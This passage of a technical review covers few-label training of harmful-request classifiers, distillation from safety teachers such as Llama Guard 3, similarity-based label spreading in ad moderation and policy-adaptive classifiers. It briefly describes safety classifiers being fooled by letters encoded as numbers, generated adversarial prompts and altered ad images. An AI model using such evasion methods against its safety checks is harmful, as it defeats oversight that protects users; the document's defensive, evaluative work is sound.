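
On requests of more than 1,000 tokens, the average AUC fell to 0.554, close to guessing. The activations the method uses shift as a text gets longer, so those of a long harmful request may have little in common with those of a short one. Adding a second bank of 50 longer examples per class raised the AUC to 0.722, and also scoring long requests in pieces raised it to 0.828. The labelled examples had to cover different lengths, just as those in the earlier twenty-topic example had to cover both questions and commands. The sentence encoder's performance dropped less. It still reached AUCs of 0.811 and 0.758 from only the first 256 tokens of each long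 request, because the harmful subject usually ran through the whole text.

### Why a handful of labels can seem enough

Some researchers report success with far fewer labels. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024), Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of a model with half a billion parameters. With 15 labelled examples, it reached an F1 of 0.87 and outperformed GPT-4o, then a leading model. But in both the training and test sets, all the unsafe examples came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, a collection of real conversations, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising the source of a text.

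Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that this kind of problem is common. On several public safety datasets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model was already close to its best performance with 32 labels. In many such datasets, individual words are enough to reveal the label. Success on them does not reliably carry over to other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another.

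Wu and Wei therefore built harder datasets from pairs of near-identical texts. For one of them, Claude rewrote harmful requests from 31 public sources and gave each a harmless twin. For example, a question about printing passable banknotes at home became one about printing stage money. The median pair differs by seven words. A request's closest neighbour in such a dataset will often be its twin, which has the opposite label, so copying labels between neighbours would often produce wrong labels. Probes can still learn to separate the pairs, but with few labels they do little better than guessing. Real traffic probably contains fewer near-copies than these datasets, and so falls between them and the easy public datasets in difficulty.

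Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels, and found that the following formula describes the results fairly well:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N)

Here error is 1 minus the AUC, D is the number of labels, and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. The floor is the lowest error the model can reach with unlimited labels, and it falls as models grow. B depends on the task and the model family. The error starts at 0.5, the error of random guessing, and falls halfway to the floor when D equals B/√N.

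They studied B most closely on a different task, telling true statements from false ones. There, B was 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 models and 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 models. A model with 9 billion parameters would need about 1,130 labels to reach the halfway point with the first value and about 130 with the second. The numbers for harmful requests will differ, but if newer models also need fewer labels there, unlabelled requests will have fewer labels to replace.

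## Experiments that distil a safety teacher

A developer whose teacher model can already judge harm can train a student to copy either the teacher's verdicts or its similarities between requests, which is called relational distillation. Published experiments on safety classifiers copy the verdicts. No study appears to have tested relational distillation on harmful requests, toxic speech or content moderation, so the evidence on it for text comes from general-purpose sentence encoders.

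The closest safety studies use a teacher's output for each input. *ToXCL* (2024) trains a toxic-speech classifier on a teacher's class probabilities. *LOKI* (2025) trains a small student model to predict which search queries will return scam websites. The teacher receives both the query and the search results, and the student learns to match the teacher's score from the query alone.

### Copying a safety model's verdicts

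Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, compressed Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, into a DeBERTa model with 435 million. For each example, the student minimises

(1 − λ) × KL(teacher, student) + λ × cross-entropy(label, student)

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the cross-entropy measures how far they are from the dataset's label. If the teacher's probability of harm is p and the label is c (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the student's best output is (1 − λ)p + λc. Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so if the teacher wrongly assigns 0.9 to a request correctly labelled 0, the student's best output is 0.45.

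The student did best with the teacher's probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. When the teacher's rounded verdict contradicts the label, the two cancel out to a target of exactly 0.5, and the student's answer depends on what it has learned from similar requests.

Existing datasets covered too few kinds of harmful request, so Lee and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 more. The teacher labelled each new request three times, once with a refusal, once with a harmful answer and once with no answer. A density-based clustering algorithm found 65 groups in the original requests and 332 after the additions. Labelling these groups by hand would take at least 332 labels, even if all the examples in each group shared a label. The groups did not need to be this uniform, because the teacher judged each new example separately.

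The table shows averages over four benchmarks, two of requests alone and two of requests with answers. AUPRC is the area under a plot of precision against recall. Like F1, it depends on the proportion of harmful examples.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.748 | not available |
| Student without synthetic requests | 435 million | 0.727 | 0.796 |
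| Student with synthetic requests | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The student could outperform its teacher because it also learned from the labels in WildGuardMix. Its F1 was higher than the teacher's on WildGuardMix (0.758 against 0.685) and ToxicChat (0.628 against 0.486), but lower on the OpenAI set (0.724 against 0.806) and HarmBench.

Another test measured how well the student stands in for the teacher on unusual text. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts whose answers the student would score as harmful. The student gave them an average score of 0.83 and the teacher gave them 0.82. When they repeated the test with two older small classifiers in place of the student, those classifiers gave scores of 0.84 and the teacher gave 0.00.

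*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) also used Llama Guard 3 as the teacher. The teacher classified about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets as safe or as one of seven categories of harm, and six kinds of student learned from its classifications. The test set had 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, whose labels did not come from the teacher. Many of the harmless prompts resemble violations.

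| Classifier | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

Verdicts therefore transfer well to much smaller models. DistilBERT takes about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary desktop processor. But the false-positive rate ranged from 3.8% to 25.2% across students of the same teacher, and was highest for a classifier that only counts short sequences of words and characters. Whatever the teacher's verdicts are, a student needs enough capacity to represent the difference between a violation and a harmless request that resembles one.

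If 0.1% of requests were harmful, the Qwen student would, at its test rates, still raise 54 false alarms for every harmful request it caught, although ordinary traffic probably contains fewer look-alikes than this test. Rarity also affects training. About 68% of the training prompts were safe, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave extra weight to examples from rarer categories. Without that weight, recall in one small student fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

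### Similarity finds examples and a teacher judges them

Kumar and colleagues used similarity to help build Google's filter for offensive ads, but not to decide the final labels. They started with a small set of ads that people had marked as offensive and built a graph linking ads with similar images or landing pages. They used label propagation through this graph to find other ads that were likely to be offensive, then collected borderline pairs of search queries and ads near those ads.

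People labelled several thousand of these pairs, and their labels helped train a large Gemini model as the teacher. The teacher then labelled billions of pairs, including millions found through the graph, and a small student model learned from the teacher's labels alone.

The graph could not have supplied these labels, because an ad may be offensive for one query and harmless for another. An ad for a "night out" dress is ordinarily harmless, but it is offensive beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. The ad has the same neighbours in the graph both times, so only judging the ad and query together can separate the cases. A harmful-request classifier has the same problem when context determines whether a request is harmful.

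The student's area under the precision-recall curve was more than double that of an earlier small classifier trained only on human labels. In live traffic, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% at the same false-positive rate. These gains come from the whole redesign, which also widened the network, and Kumar and colleagues do not report how much each part contributed. A separate Gemini model judged the live test. Its architecture differed from the teacher's to reduce shared errors, but models from one family may still make some of the same mistakes.

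In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave similarity a larger role. Their classifier reads each request together with the most similar labelled examples from a database, which the developer can update without retraining the model.

Similar examples can mislead a classifier. For a harmless remark about disliking the colour black, the system may retrieve a racist sentence with nearly the same words. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the teacher on both misleading and helpful examples, always with the correct verdict as the target, so that it would learn when to ignore the retrieved examples. They then trained a student with 149 million parameters to match the teacher's output probabilities. The student reached 98.5% of WildGuard's performance across ten benchmarks.

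### What text encoders keep when they copy similarities

*Relational Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a student to match the distances and angles between a teacher's outputs for different examples, instead of matching each output individually. One advantage for text is that the student's vectors can be shorter than the teacher's. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) trains a 480-million-parameter encoder on similarities for this reason, since copying the teacher's vectors directly would require vectors of equal length or an extra layer to convert them. *Compressed Concatenation of Small Embedding Models* (2025) trains a single-layer network to shorten the joined vectors of several encoders while preserving the cosine similarities between passages.

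Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) report in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* how much such a student loses. Their student, trained without labels, stores one vector per word and represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors. In each batch of 128 sentences, they divided the teacher's cosine similarities between one sentence and the other 127 by 0.05 and applied a softmax to get probabilities. The student learned to reproduce these probabilities.

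The division makes the method sensitive to close neighbours. If a sentence has cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with three others, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0. Dong and colleagues' squared-error loss, by contrast, weights an error of a given size equally for near and distant pairs.

The table compares the teacher, which uses 768 numbers per sentence, with a student that uses 256. Each type of task has its own scale.

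| Task | Datasets | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 10 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Classification | 12 | 77.2 | 67.3 |
| Clustering | 11 | 46.8 | 36.7 |

The student, which had learned only to copy the teacher's similarity structure, lost more on classification and clustering than on rating similarity. On one similarity dataset, it took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, against 52.7 for the teacher. Most of the student's quality came from the steps before distillation. The word vectors that Wada and colleagues extracted from the teacher scored 44.2 on average over 56 tasks. Keeping only selected directions of variation raised the score to 49.9, and distillation raised it to 52.0, compared with 64.1 for the teacher.

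When selecting directions, they discarded the few along which sentences varied most. The one with the most variation partly measured formality. Removing such a direction could help a student detect harm, which differences in style can obscure, but Wada and colleagues found that discarding the top directions often made classification worse.

None of these studies tests near-identical texts with opposite verdicts. Wada and colleagues' student must fail on some of them, because an average ignores word order. "I want to protect my sister, not hurt her" and "I want to hurt my sister, not protect her" contain the same words, so they get identical vectors and no classifier can separate them. A student that accounts for word order could avoid this failure.

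Training any student on random batches would also rarely compare a request directly with its near-copy. In a collection of 100,000 requests, the two have a 0.13% chance of landing in the same batch of 128. A developer could place near-copies in the same batch on purpose, but the student would still learn only the teacher's similarity score for the pair, which may be high.

Other work combines similarities with labels. *Giga-Embeddings* trains directly on matched pairs as well as distilling. *MLKD-BERT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, also uses the teacher's class probabilities and the true labels. Its reason for copying similarities is that examples with the same label tend to be more alike, which is a form of the cluster assumption.

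### What similarities leave out

A safety classifier typically computes its verdict as a weighted sum of its last activations. Response distillation trains the student to reproduce that sum, while relational distillation teaches it how the activations for different requests compare, but not the weights that turn them into a verdict. In the earlier twenty-topic example, a teacher that uses the harm entry can already classify requests, but a student that copies the similarities needs labels to learn to do the same.

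The developer could instead calculate similarities from the teacher's verdicts, scoring each pair of requests 1 if their verdicts match and 0 if they differ. One labelled request would then be enough to identify which group is harmful and which is harmless. But the developer would need every verdict to calculate these similarities, so they could train the student directly on the verdicts.

Similarities are more useful when the teacher has no classifier for the policy. Those cases have become less common because models like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a written policy. A general encoder may still help when such a model is too expensive to run on many requests or unreliable in a specialist domain.

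Relational distillation can also help when one student serves several policies. For a million requests and ten policies, response distillation takes ten million verdicts if the teacher judges each policy separately, whereas relational distillation requires the teacher to process each request only once. The developer can then fit a small classifier for each policy on labels made under that policy, and replace it when the policy changes. This works only if the student's vectors preserve the distinctions required to apply every policy, including future revisions.

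The two kinds of signal can also complement each other. Chung and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, added embeddings from the image model CLIP to a student already learning from GPT-4.1's labels. Accuracy rose from 95.2% to 97.2% on flowers and from 87.7% to 88.5% on satellite scenes, though the second gain is about the size of the variation between runs. The test does not isolate the value of relations, because it used the embeddings themselves rather than the similarities between them, and they came from a different model than GPT-4.1.

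### Combining a teacher's labels with trusted ones

Chung and Chen's method, ZeroMatch, combines response distillation with semi-supervised learning.

1. The student learns to predict the teacher's labels for all the training data.
2. It then trains on the trusted labels and on its own confident predictions, with a consistency method similar to FixMatch.
3. During step 2, a second output layer continues to predict the teacher's labels. This preserves what the student learned from the teacher while leaving the main output free to disagree.

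They tested it on Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics, with 250 trusted labels and 500,000 training questions. Without a teacher, the semi-supervised method reached 64.8%.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary training on both kinds of label | ZeroMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, weakest version | 35.3% | 36.4% | 67.1% |
| FLAN-T5, best version | 66.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
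| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 71.3% |

Adding trusted labels to the teacher's labels did little to make up for a bad teacher. The teacher's labels outnumbered the 250 trusted ones by about 2,000 to one, and the student's accuracy stayed close to the weakest teacher's. ZeroMatch did far better because it treats the two sources separately. But most of the improvement, from 36.4% to 67.1%, came from the trusted labels and the unlabelled questions, since the semi-supervised method reached 64.8% without a teacher.

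Yahoo Answers is also a favourable test, because its classes are topics. Harm may be more like the star ratings in Amazon reviews, another of their datasets, where good and bad reviews can be about the same product. Both tests used 25 trusted labels per class.

| Dataset | Semi-supervised, no teacher | GPT-4o alone | ZeroMatch with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 64.8% | 68.8% | 70.9% |
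| Amazon reviews (ratings) | 45.0% | 59.1% | 60.1% |

GPT-4o beat the semi-supervised method by 4 points on topics and 14 on ratings. These results fit the idea that a teacher's judgement helps more when the classes don't correspond to topics, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Chung and Chen did not test ZeroMatch on harmful requests. They also used equal numbers of trusted labels per class, which would be expensive to collect for a rare class.

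### Which of the teacher's errors a few labels can correct

A student can overcome a teacher's scattered errors by learning from its correct verdicts on similar requests, but not when the teacher allows every request of one kind. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues probably found such a case. On their full test set, the teacher and the students all had an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall of about 0.14 for the category "harmful advice". They concluded that the category was badly defined, since models of very different sizes and designs failed in the same way. But the students had all learned from one teacher, so their shared failure is only weak evidence that the definition was bad.

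The teacher also used a different policy. Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialised advice, such as medical or legal. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues widened it to include other harm presented as advice. The teacher had no category for these additions, so it would have labelled them as safe or as some other offence, and the models mostly made these two errors. On test prompts labelled under the original standard, the teacher's F1 for advice was better but still poor, at 0.42.

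They used what they knew about the sources to correct two other kinds of omission in the training labels. They marked 1,711 artificial records as containing personal information, and they rechecked the prompts that the teacher had called safe in two collections of harmful prompts. These changes affected less than 3% of the training data and made no clear difference to the overall scores of the one small student they tested.

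Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect from targeted examples. Their student and its teacher both failed to detect harmful requests with letters encoded as numbers, with an AUPRC below 0.5. Fine-tuning the student on 25 such requests and answers, mixed with ordinary training data, raised its AUPRC above 0.9. Encoded text is easy to recognise by its form, so this failure was probably easier to correct than one that depends on intent.

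If the teacher places a kind of harmful request among harmless ones, a student trained on the teacher's similarities will do the same. The training loss will not reveal this error, because the student has copied the similarities correctly. Labels can correct it only if the student's vectors for these harmful requests still differ from those for the harmless ones.

In both cases, the trusted labels must include the requests the teacher gets wrong. Random sampling may need hundreds of harmful examples to find a small blind spot. Searching by source or by type of attack takes far fewer labels but finds only the blind spots somebody thought to look for.

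## Deployed moderation that spreads labels by similarity

Large platforms already copy moderation verdicts from one item to similar ones. The most detailed published account is *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's pipeline for image ads. The pipeline copies final verdicts only between near-identical images, so its success supports a much narrower assumption than the one needed to classify large groups of requests from a few labels.

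### How Google's image pipeline works

Google wanted to enforce a policy on nudity and sexual content with a large model that reads images and text. Running the model on every image would have cost too much, so the pipeline sends only selected images to the model.

1. It collects suspects. It links images whose embeddings are closer than a threshold, then spreads labels through this graph from known violations to similar images. It also adds images from accounts with past violations and, in some cases, images that score high on older classifiers.
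2. It removes repeats. It drops images that the model reviewed on earlier days, keeps one copy of each duplicate, and drops inactive ads. It then picks a varied sample that covers as much of the graph as possible.
3. The large model reviews the sample. It answers a question such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?" Policy experts tested different wordings on a small labelled set, and Google then tuned the prompt further by training.
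4. It spreads the verdicts to similar images from past traffic. It also stores some of the reviewed images and labels new ones that are near-duplicates of them.
5. It starts again, using all the newly labelled images as known examples in step 1.

Google ran this pipeline on 400 million images from a 30-day period. The model reviewed fewer than 0.1% of them, or about 400,000. Spreading its labels to similar images then doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The pipeline labelled about twice as many images as an older classifier did, with higher precision. It also helped remove more than 15% of the views of violating image ads under this policy.

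Most of the thousandfold saving comes from choosing which images to review, not from spreading labels. Spreading doubled the positive labels, so each violation the model found led, on average, to only one more. If each reviewed image had represented a group of 1,000 images with the same correct label, spreading would have added far more. Most of the 400 million images probably received no label from this pipeline.

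A loose match is enough to send an ad for review, because a mistake only leads to one unnecessary check. Copying a label from one ad to another requires a much closer match, because a mistake blocks an acceptable ad or lets a forbidden one run.

Both jobs depend on the embedding. Qiao and colleagues call the method's success "a strong function of the representations" and found that embeddings relating images to text worked better than those built from one kind of data. They give no figures for this comparison and tested the pipeline on only one policy.

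The pipeline can also miss a whole kind of violation. If an image resembles no known violation, comes from an account with a clean record and scores low on the older classifiers, the pipeline never sends it to the large model. Repeating the cycle does not help unless a chain of similar images connects the image to a known violation.

### Spending expert labels where groups mix

A later Google method looks for groups with mixed labels. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, explain it using clickbait ads.

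1. A language model labels a large set of ads from a written description of clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, and the model misses many of them at this stage.
2. The method clusters the ads labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. In each overlap, it finds ads that lie close together but have opposite labels, and sends these pairs to experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the space.
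4. It uses some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang compared this with fine-tuning on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, using two small Gemini models and two tasks. The last six rows of the table show Cohen's kappa.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
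|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads for training | about 400 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled ads for testing | about 250 | about 150 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
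| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

About 40% of the ads in the expert sets were violations. If a model also marks about 40% as violations, a kappa of 0.36 means it agrees with the experts on 69% of ads and 0.56 means 79%, while the experts agree with each other on 91%. The larger model improved a lot but stayed well below the experts. The smaller model did no better than it had with crowd labels, though it needed far fewer labels.

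These experiments used 250 to 400 times fewer training labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

The experiments do not show how much of the gain came from choosing confusable pairs, because experts also replaced crowd workers and the share of violations rose from about 5% to about 40%. A test with 400 randomly chosen examples labelled by experts would have helped to separate these effects, but Krause and Chang do not report one. Label quality matters, since they found that the method reliably beat crowdsourced data only when labellers agreed with a kappa above 0.8. The test ads also came from the same selection process, so the scores measure performance on close cases, not ordinary traffic.

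In the earlier example of 1,000 grouped requests, 30 of them harmful, a system that reviews one representative and copies the verdict to the rest has a 97% chance of allowing all 30. Krause and Chang's method would instead start from whichever of the 30 the first model flags, find similar requests that it did not flag, and ask experts to label both. This takes more labels, but it can teach the model how the policy separates harmful from harmless requests within the group. A developer could use both methods, copying verdicts between near-duplicates and saving expert time for areas where similar requests get opposite verdicts.

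But the expert method can also miss violations. If the first model labels every example of one kind of violation as benign, those examples may lie far from any cluster of flagged ads, and then no expert will see them.

### What deployment reports leave uncounted

To know how much a system misses, a developer needs an estimate of all violations, including those no system flagged. Qiao and colleagues report removing over 15% of violating views, but they don't explain how they estimated the total or how much of the rest other systems caught.

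Google's follow-up has the same problem. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), experts and a language model write short descriptions of what a policy forbids and allows. The system compares each image's embedding with those of the descriptions. It decides clear cases automatically and sends unclear ones to a language model, then to a person if necessary. It also copies violation labels to similar images. In a test on tobacco images, the system found 63.4% of the violations that either it or an older classifier found, and the older classifier found 48.2%.

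Those two shares add up to 111.6%, so only 11.6% of the violations in the pool were found by both systems. The new system caught 11.6/48.2, or 24%, of what the older one found. If the two systems' successes were independent, the new system would also catch about 24% of all violations, not 63.4%. Luo and colleagues do not make this estimate, and independence is doubtful. True recall is lower than 24% if some violations are hard for both systems, and higher if each system specialises in what the other misses.

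Random sampling gives a better answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to violating content. Pinterest samples risky-looking items more often but gives them less weight, so an item ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. Every item can be selected, including those that the enforcement systems classify as safe.

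A language model labels the sample, and its false positives can inflate the measured rate of rare harms. Suppose 0.1% of views are violating, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9%, or 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Pinterest can correct for this if it knows the model's error rates, but it keeps the absolute figures for sensitive policies confidential.

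Outside investigators can show that a platform misses violations, but not what share it misses. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads for apps that make fake nude images, including 1,616 that Meta never acted on. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) found that Meta had approved over 3,000 pornographic ads, although the company removed identical content from ordinary users' posts. Similarity matching could have caught those ads, so the failure is better evidence about where Meta applied its tools than about whether they work.

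Copying a verdict to matching posts also copies any mistake in it. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to be violations, and automatically removes posts that match them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had added to a bank by mistake. Of the 215 users who appealed its removal, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The Board also found that Meta did not measure the banks' accuracy for individual policies. Appeals can expose wrongful removals but not missed violations, because nobody appeals when a platform wrongly leaves their post up.

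Reports on one period also provide little evidence of how people adapt. An advertiser can alter a banned image until it no longer counts as a near-duplicate, and the platform then has to review it again. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, bad actors now use generative AI to make deceptive ads at scale, which makes such variants easy to make. The loose matching that finds suspect ads may still send many variants to review. Neither Qiao and colleagues nor Krause and Chang report testing their systems against people trying to evade them.

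### From repeated images to typed requests

Advertisers reuse images, but chatbot users seldom type exactly the same request. *InstCache* (2024) tested for repeats in WildChat, a collection of about a million chatbot conversations. After removing repeats from the same address and requests that drew very short replies, it found that only 3.6% of short opening requests in the test portion matched one in the other 80% of the data. Near-matches would be more common, and so would repeats in a larger stream of traffic, but spreading verdicts only between close copies would probably cover a small share of requests.

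Loosening the match reaches more requests and introduces more errors. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, studied systems that save money by reusing a language model's earlier answer when a new query is similar enough. They tested 60,000 chat queries, which a model had written as paraphrases, and 150,000 search queries. The table shows how often the system reused an answer and how often a reused answer was wrong. (They report errors as a share of all queries, which the table converts to a share of reused answers.)

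| Minimum similarity | Chat: answers reused | Chat: reused answers wrong | Search: answers reused | Search: reused answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11% | 85.6% | 40% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 7% | 28.1% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 7% | 10.9% | 13% |

On chat queries, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of reused answers without making them more reliable. This may be partly because the datasets' labels are noisy for very similar queries, which Xin and Abouelseoud say inflates the error rates.

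Requests that need different answers can still share a safety verdict. For example, "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" are both harmless. Copied verdicts would therefore be right more often than copied answers in ordinary traffic. These datasets do not measure the errors that matter, which would be in the rare pairs where a small change of wording makes a request harmful.

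Xin and Abouelseoud also tried having a small model check uncertain matches before reusing an answer. On search queries, a general-purpose checker did worse than raising the threshold. Fine-tuning it on labelled matches from the same dataset made it useful, but required about 60,000 labels for search queries and 11,000 for chat.

Some companies already use similarity to moderate text. Microsoft's *Custom categories* compares text with examples, using embedding search and a lightweight classifier, and can be used to respond quickly to new kinds of harmful content. Microsoft gives no accuracy figures for it.

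The closest published system for conversations with an AI is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by its topic or the task requested, and the system then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned the right broad category 94% of the time, but these categories were topics rather than safety verdicts.

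Grouping was most useful for abuse that shows up only across many conversations. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judges each request separately would have missed the abuse. Staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were working together.

Clusters were a less precise guide to individual verdicts. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the classifiers generally flagged a larger share of conversations in the clusters Claude rated as more concerning. But they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction, and 31% in one about unconstrained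 role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treat these as possible classifier failures. The clusters may also have been mixed, with some of the unflagged conversations being acceptable. Cluster averages cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio cannot reliably determine a user's intent, is unsuited to finding a single extreme case, and cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic did not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on clusters alone. When a cluster looked suspicious, authorised staff reviewed the conversations in it.

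## How policy and context change the categories

A teacher computes its similarities from the text of requests, so they stay the same when a company rewrites its policy, even though the verdicts may change. Two companies can also reach opposite verdicts on the same request.

### One request under two policies

Suppose a user asks how to list the open ports on a network, a routine step in both defending and attacking a network. A homework helper's policy forbids this request along with requests for malware, while a security company's policy forbids only requests for malware. The teacher gives the port request a similarity of 0.5 to each of two malware requests and 0.2 to each of two requests about setting up a home router. The two malware requests have a similarity of 1 to each other, and so do the two router requests. All other similarities are 0.

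The total weight is 3.4 if we count each pair once. The between-class share α is the weight between harmful and harmless requests divided by twice that total.

| | Homework helper (port request forbidden) | Security tool (port request allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight between classes | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| α | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Requests that the cheapest normalised cut misplaces | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

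Under both policies, the minimum cut puts the port request with the malware. The eigenvalue λ₃ depends only on the graph, so Dong and colleagues' bound on clustering error, for a given margin factor, rises by the same factor as α, about 2.5.

A short argument, not in their paper, shows when one teacher can suit two policies. A request is "disputed" if the policies label it differently. An edge between a disputed request and an undisputed one joins different classes under exactly one policy, because only one of its ends changes label. The two values of α therefore add up to at least the weight of these edges divided by twice the total edge weight. In the example, this minimum is 1.4/6.8, or 0.21, which equals the sum of the two values, 0.06 and 0.15.

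So both values can be small only if the disputed requests have little similarity to the other requests. A developer could then treat them as a separate group and relabel it when the policy changes. Otherwise, at least one policy gives different labels to requests in the same group. The earlier negative theorems allow for this because the labelling in them can vary while the input distribution stays fixed.

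### Training on opposite labels

One way around the problem is to give the classifier the policy as well as the content. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on identical content with opposite labels under different policies. If three of five policies allow a post and two forbid it, a classifier that sees only the post can be right under at most three, so a model must use the policy's text to do better.

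The policies covered hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each area, the researchers wrote a moderately strict policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also created versions by removing single definitions, such as one protected group from a hate-speech policy, which gave 15 to 25 policies per area.

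To avoid labelling everything by hand under every policy, the team had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. A tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the content under both wordings, and people reviewed only the items whose two labels differed. The team clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. If the tool made the same mistake under both wordings, this review would have missed it, and the mistake could be in both the training and test labels.

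The tests used content and policies that the model had not seen in training. The table shows F1 for the five areas with published scores.

| Harm area | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

The model equalled or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, in all five. But Chakrabarti and colleagues did not compare it with the same model trained under a single policy, so we don't know how much the opposite labels helped. They also used only policies clear enough for people working independently to agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, and they left out rules that depend on an author's intentions, as policies on harmful requests often do.

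The opposite approach, training under one policy, did badly in a study of images. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, took 62 unsafe images and edited each one as little as possible to make it safe, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. Level 1 allows every image, while level 5 forbids even a kiss and classes 59% of the images as unsafe. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model under one level and tested it under all five. The table shows F1, except for level 1, where it shows accuracy because there are no violations.

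| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Level 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Level 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The second row shows a large drop because every training label at level 1 was "safe", and the model learned to label every request that way. The last two rows are more informative, and their drops are smaller and uneven. Training at level 4 lowered the score at level 5 by 12 points. Training at level 5 lowered the score at level 1 by 7 points but slightly raised it at levels 3 and 4.

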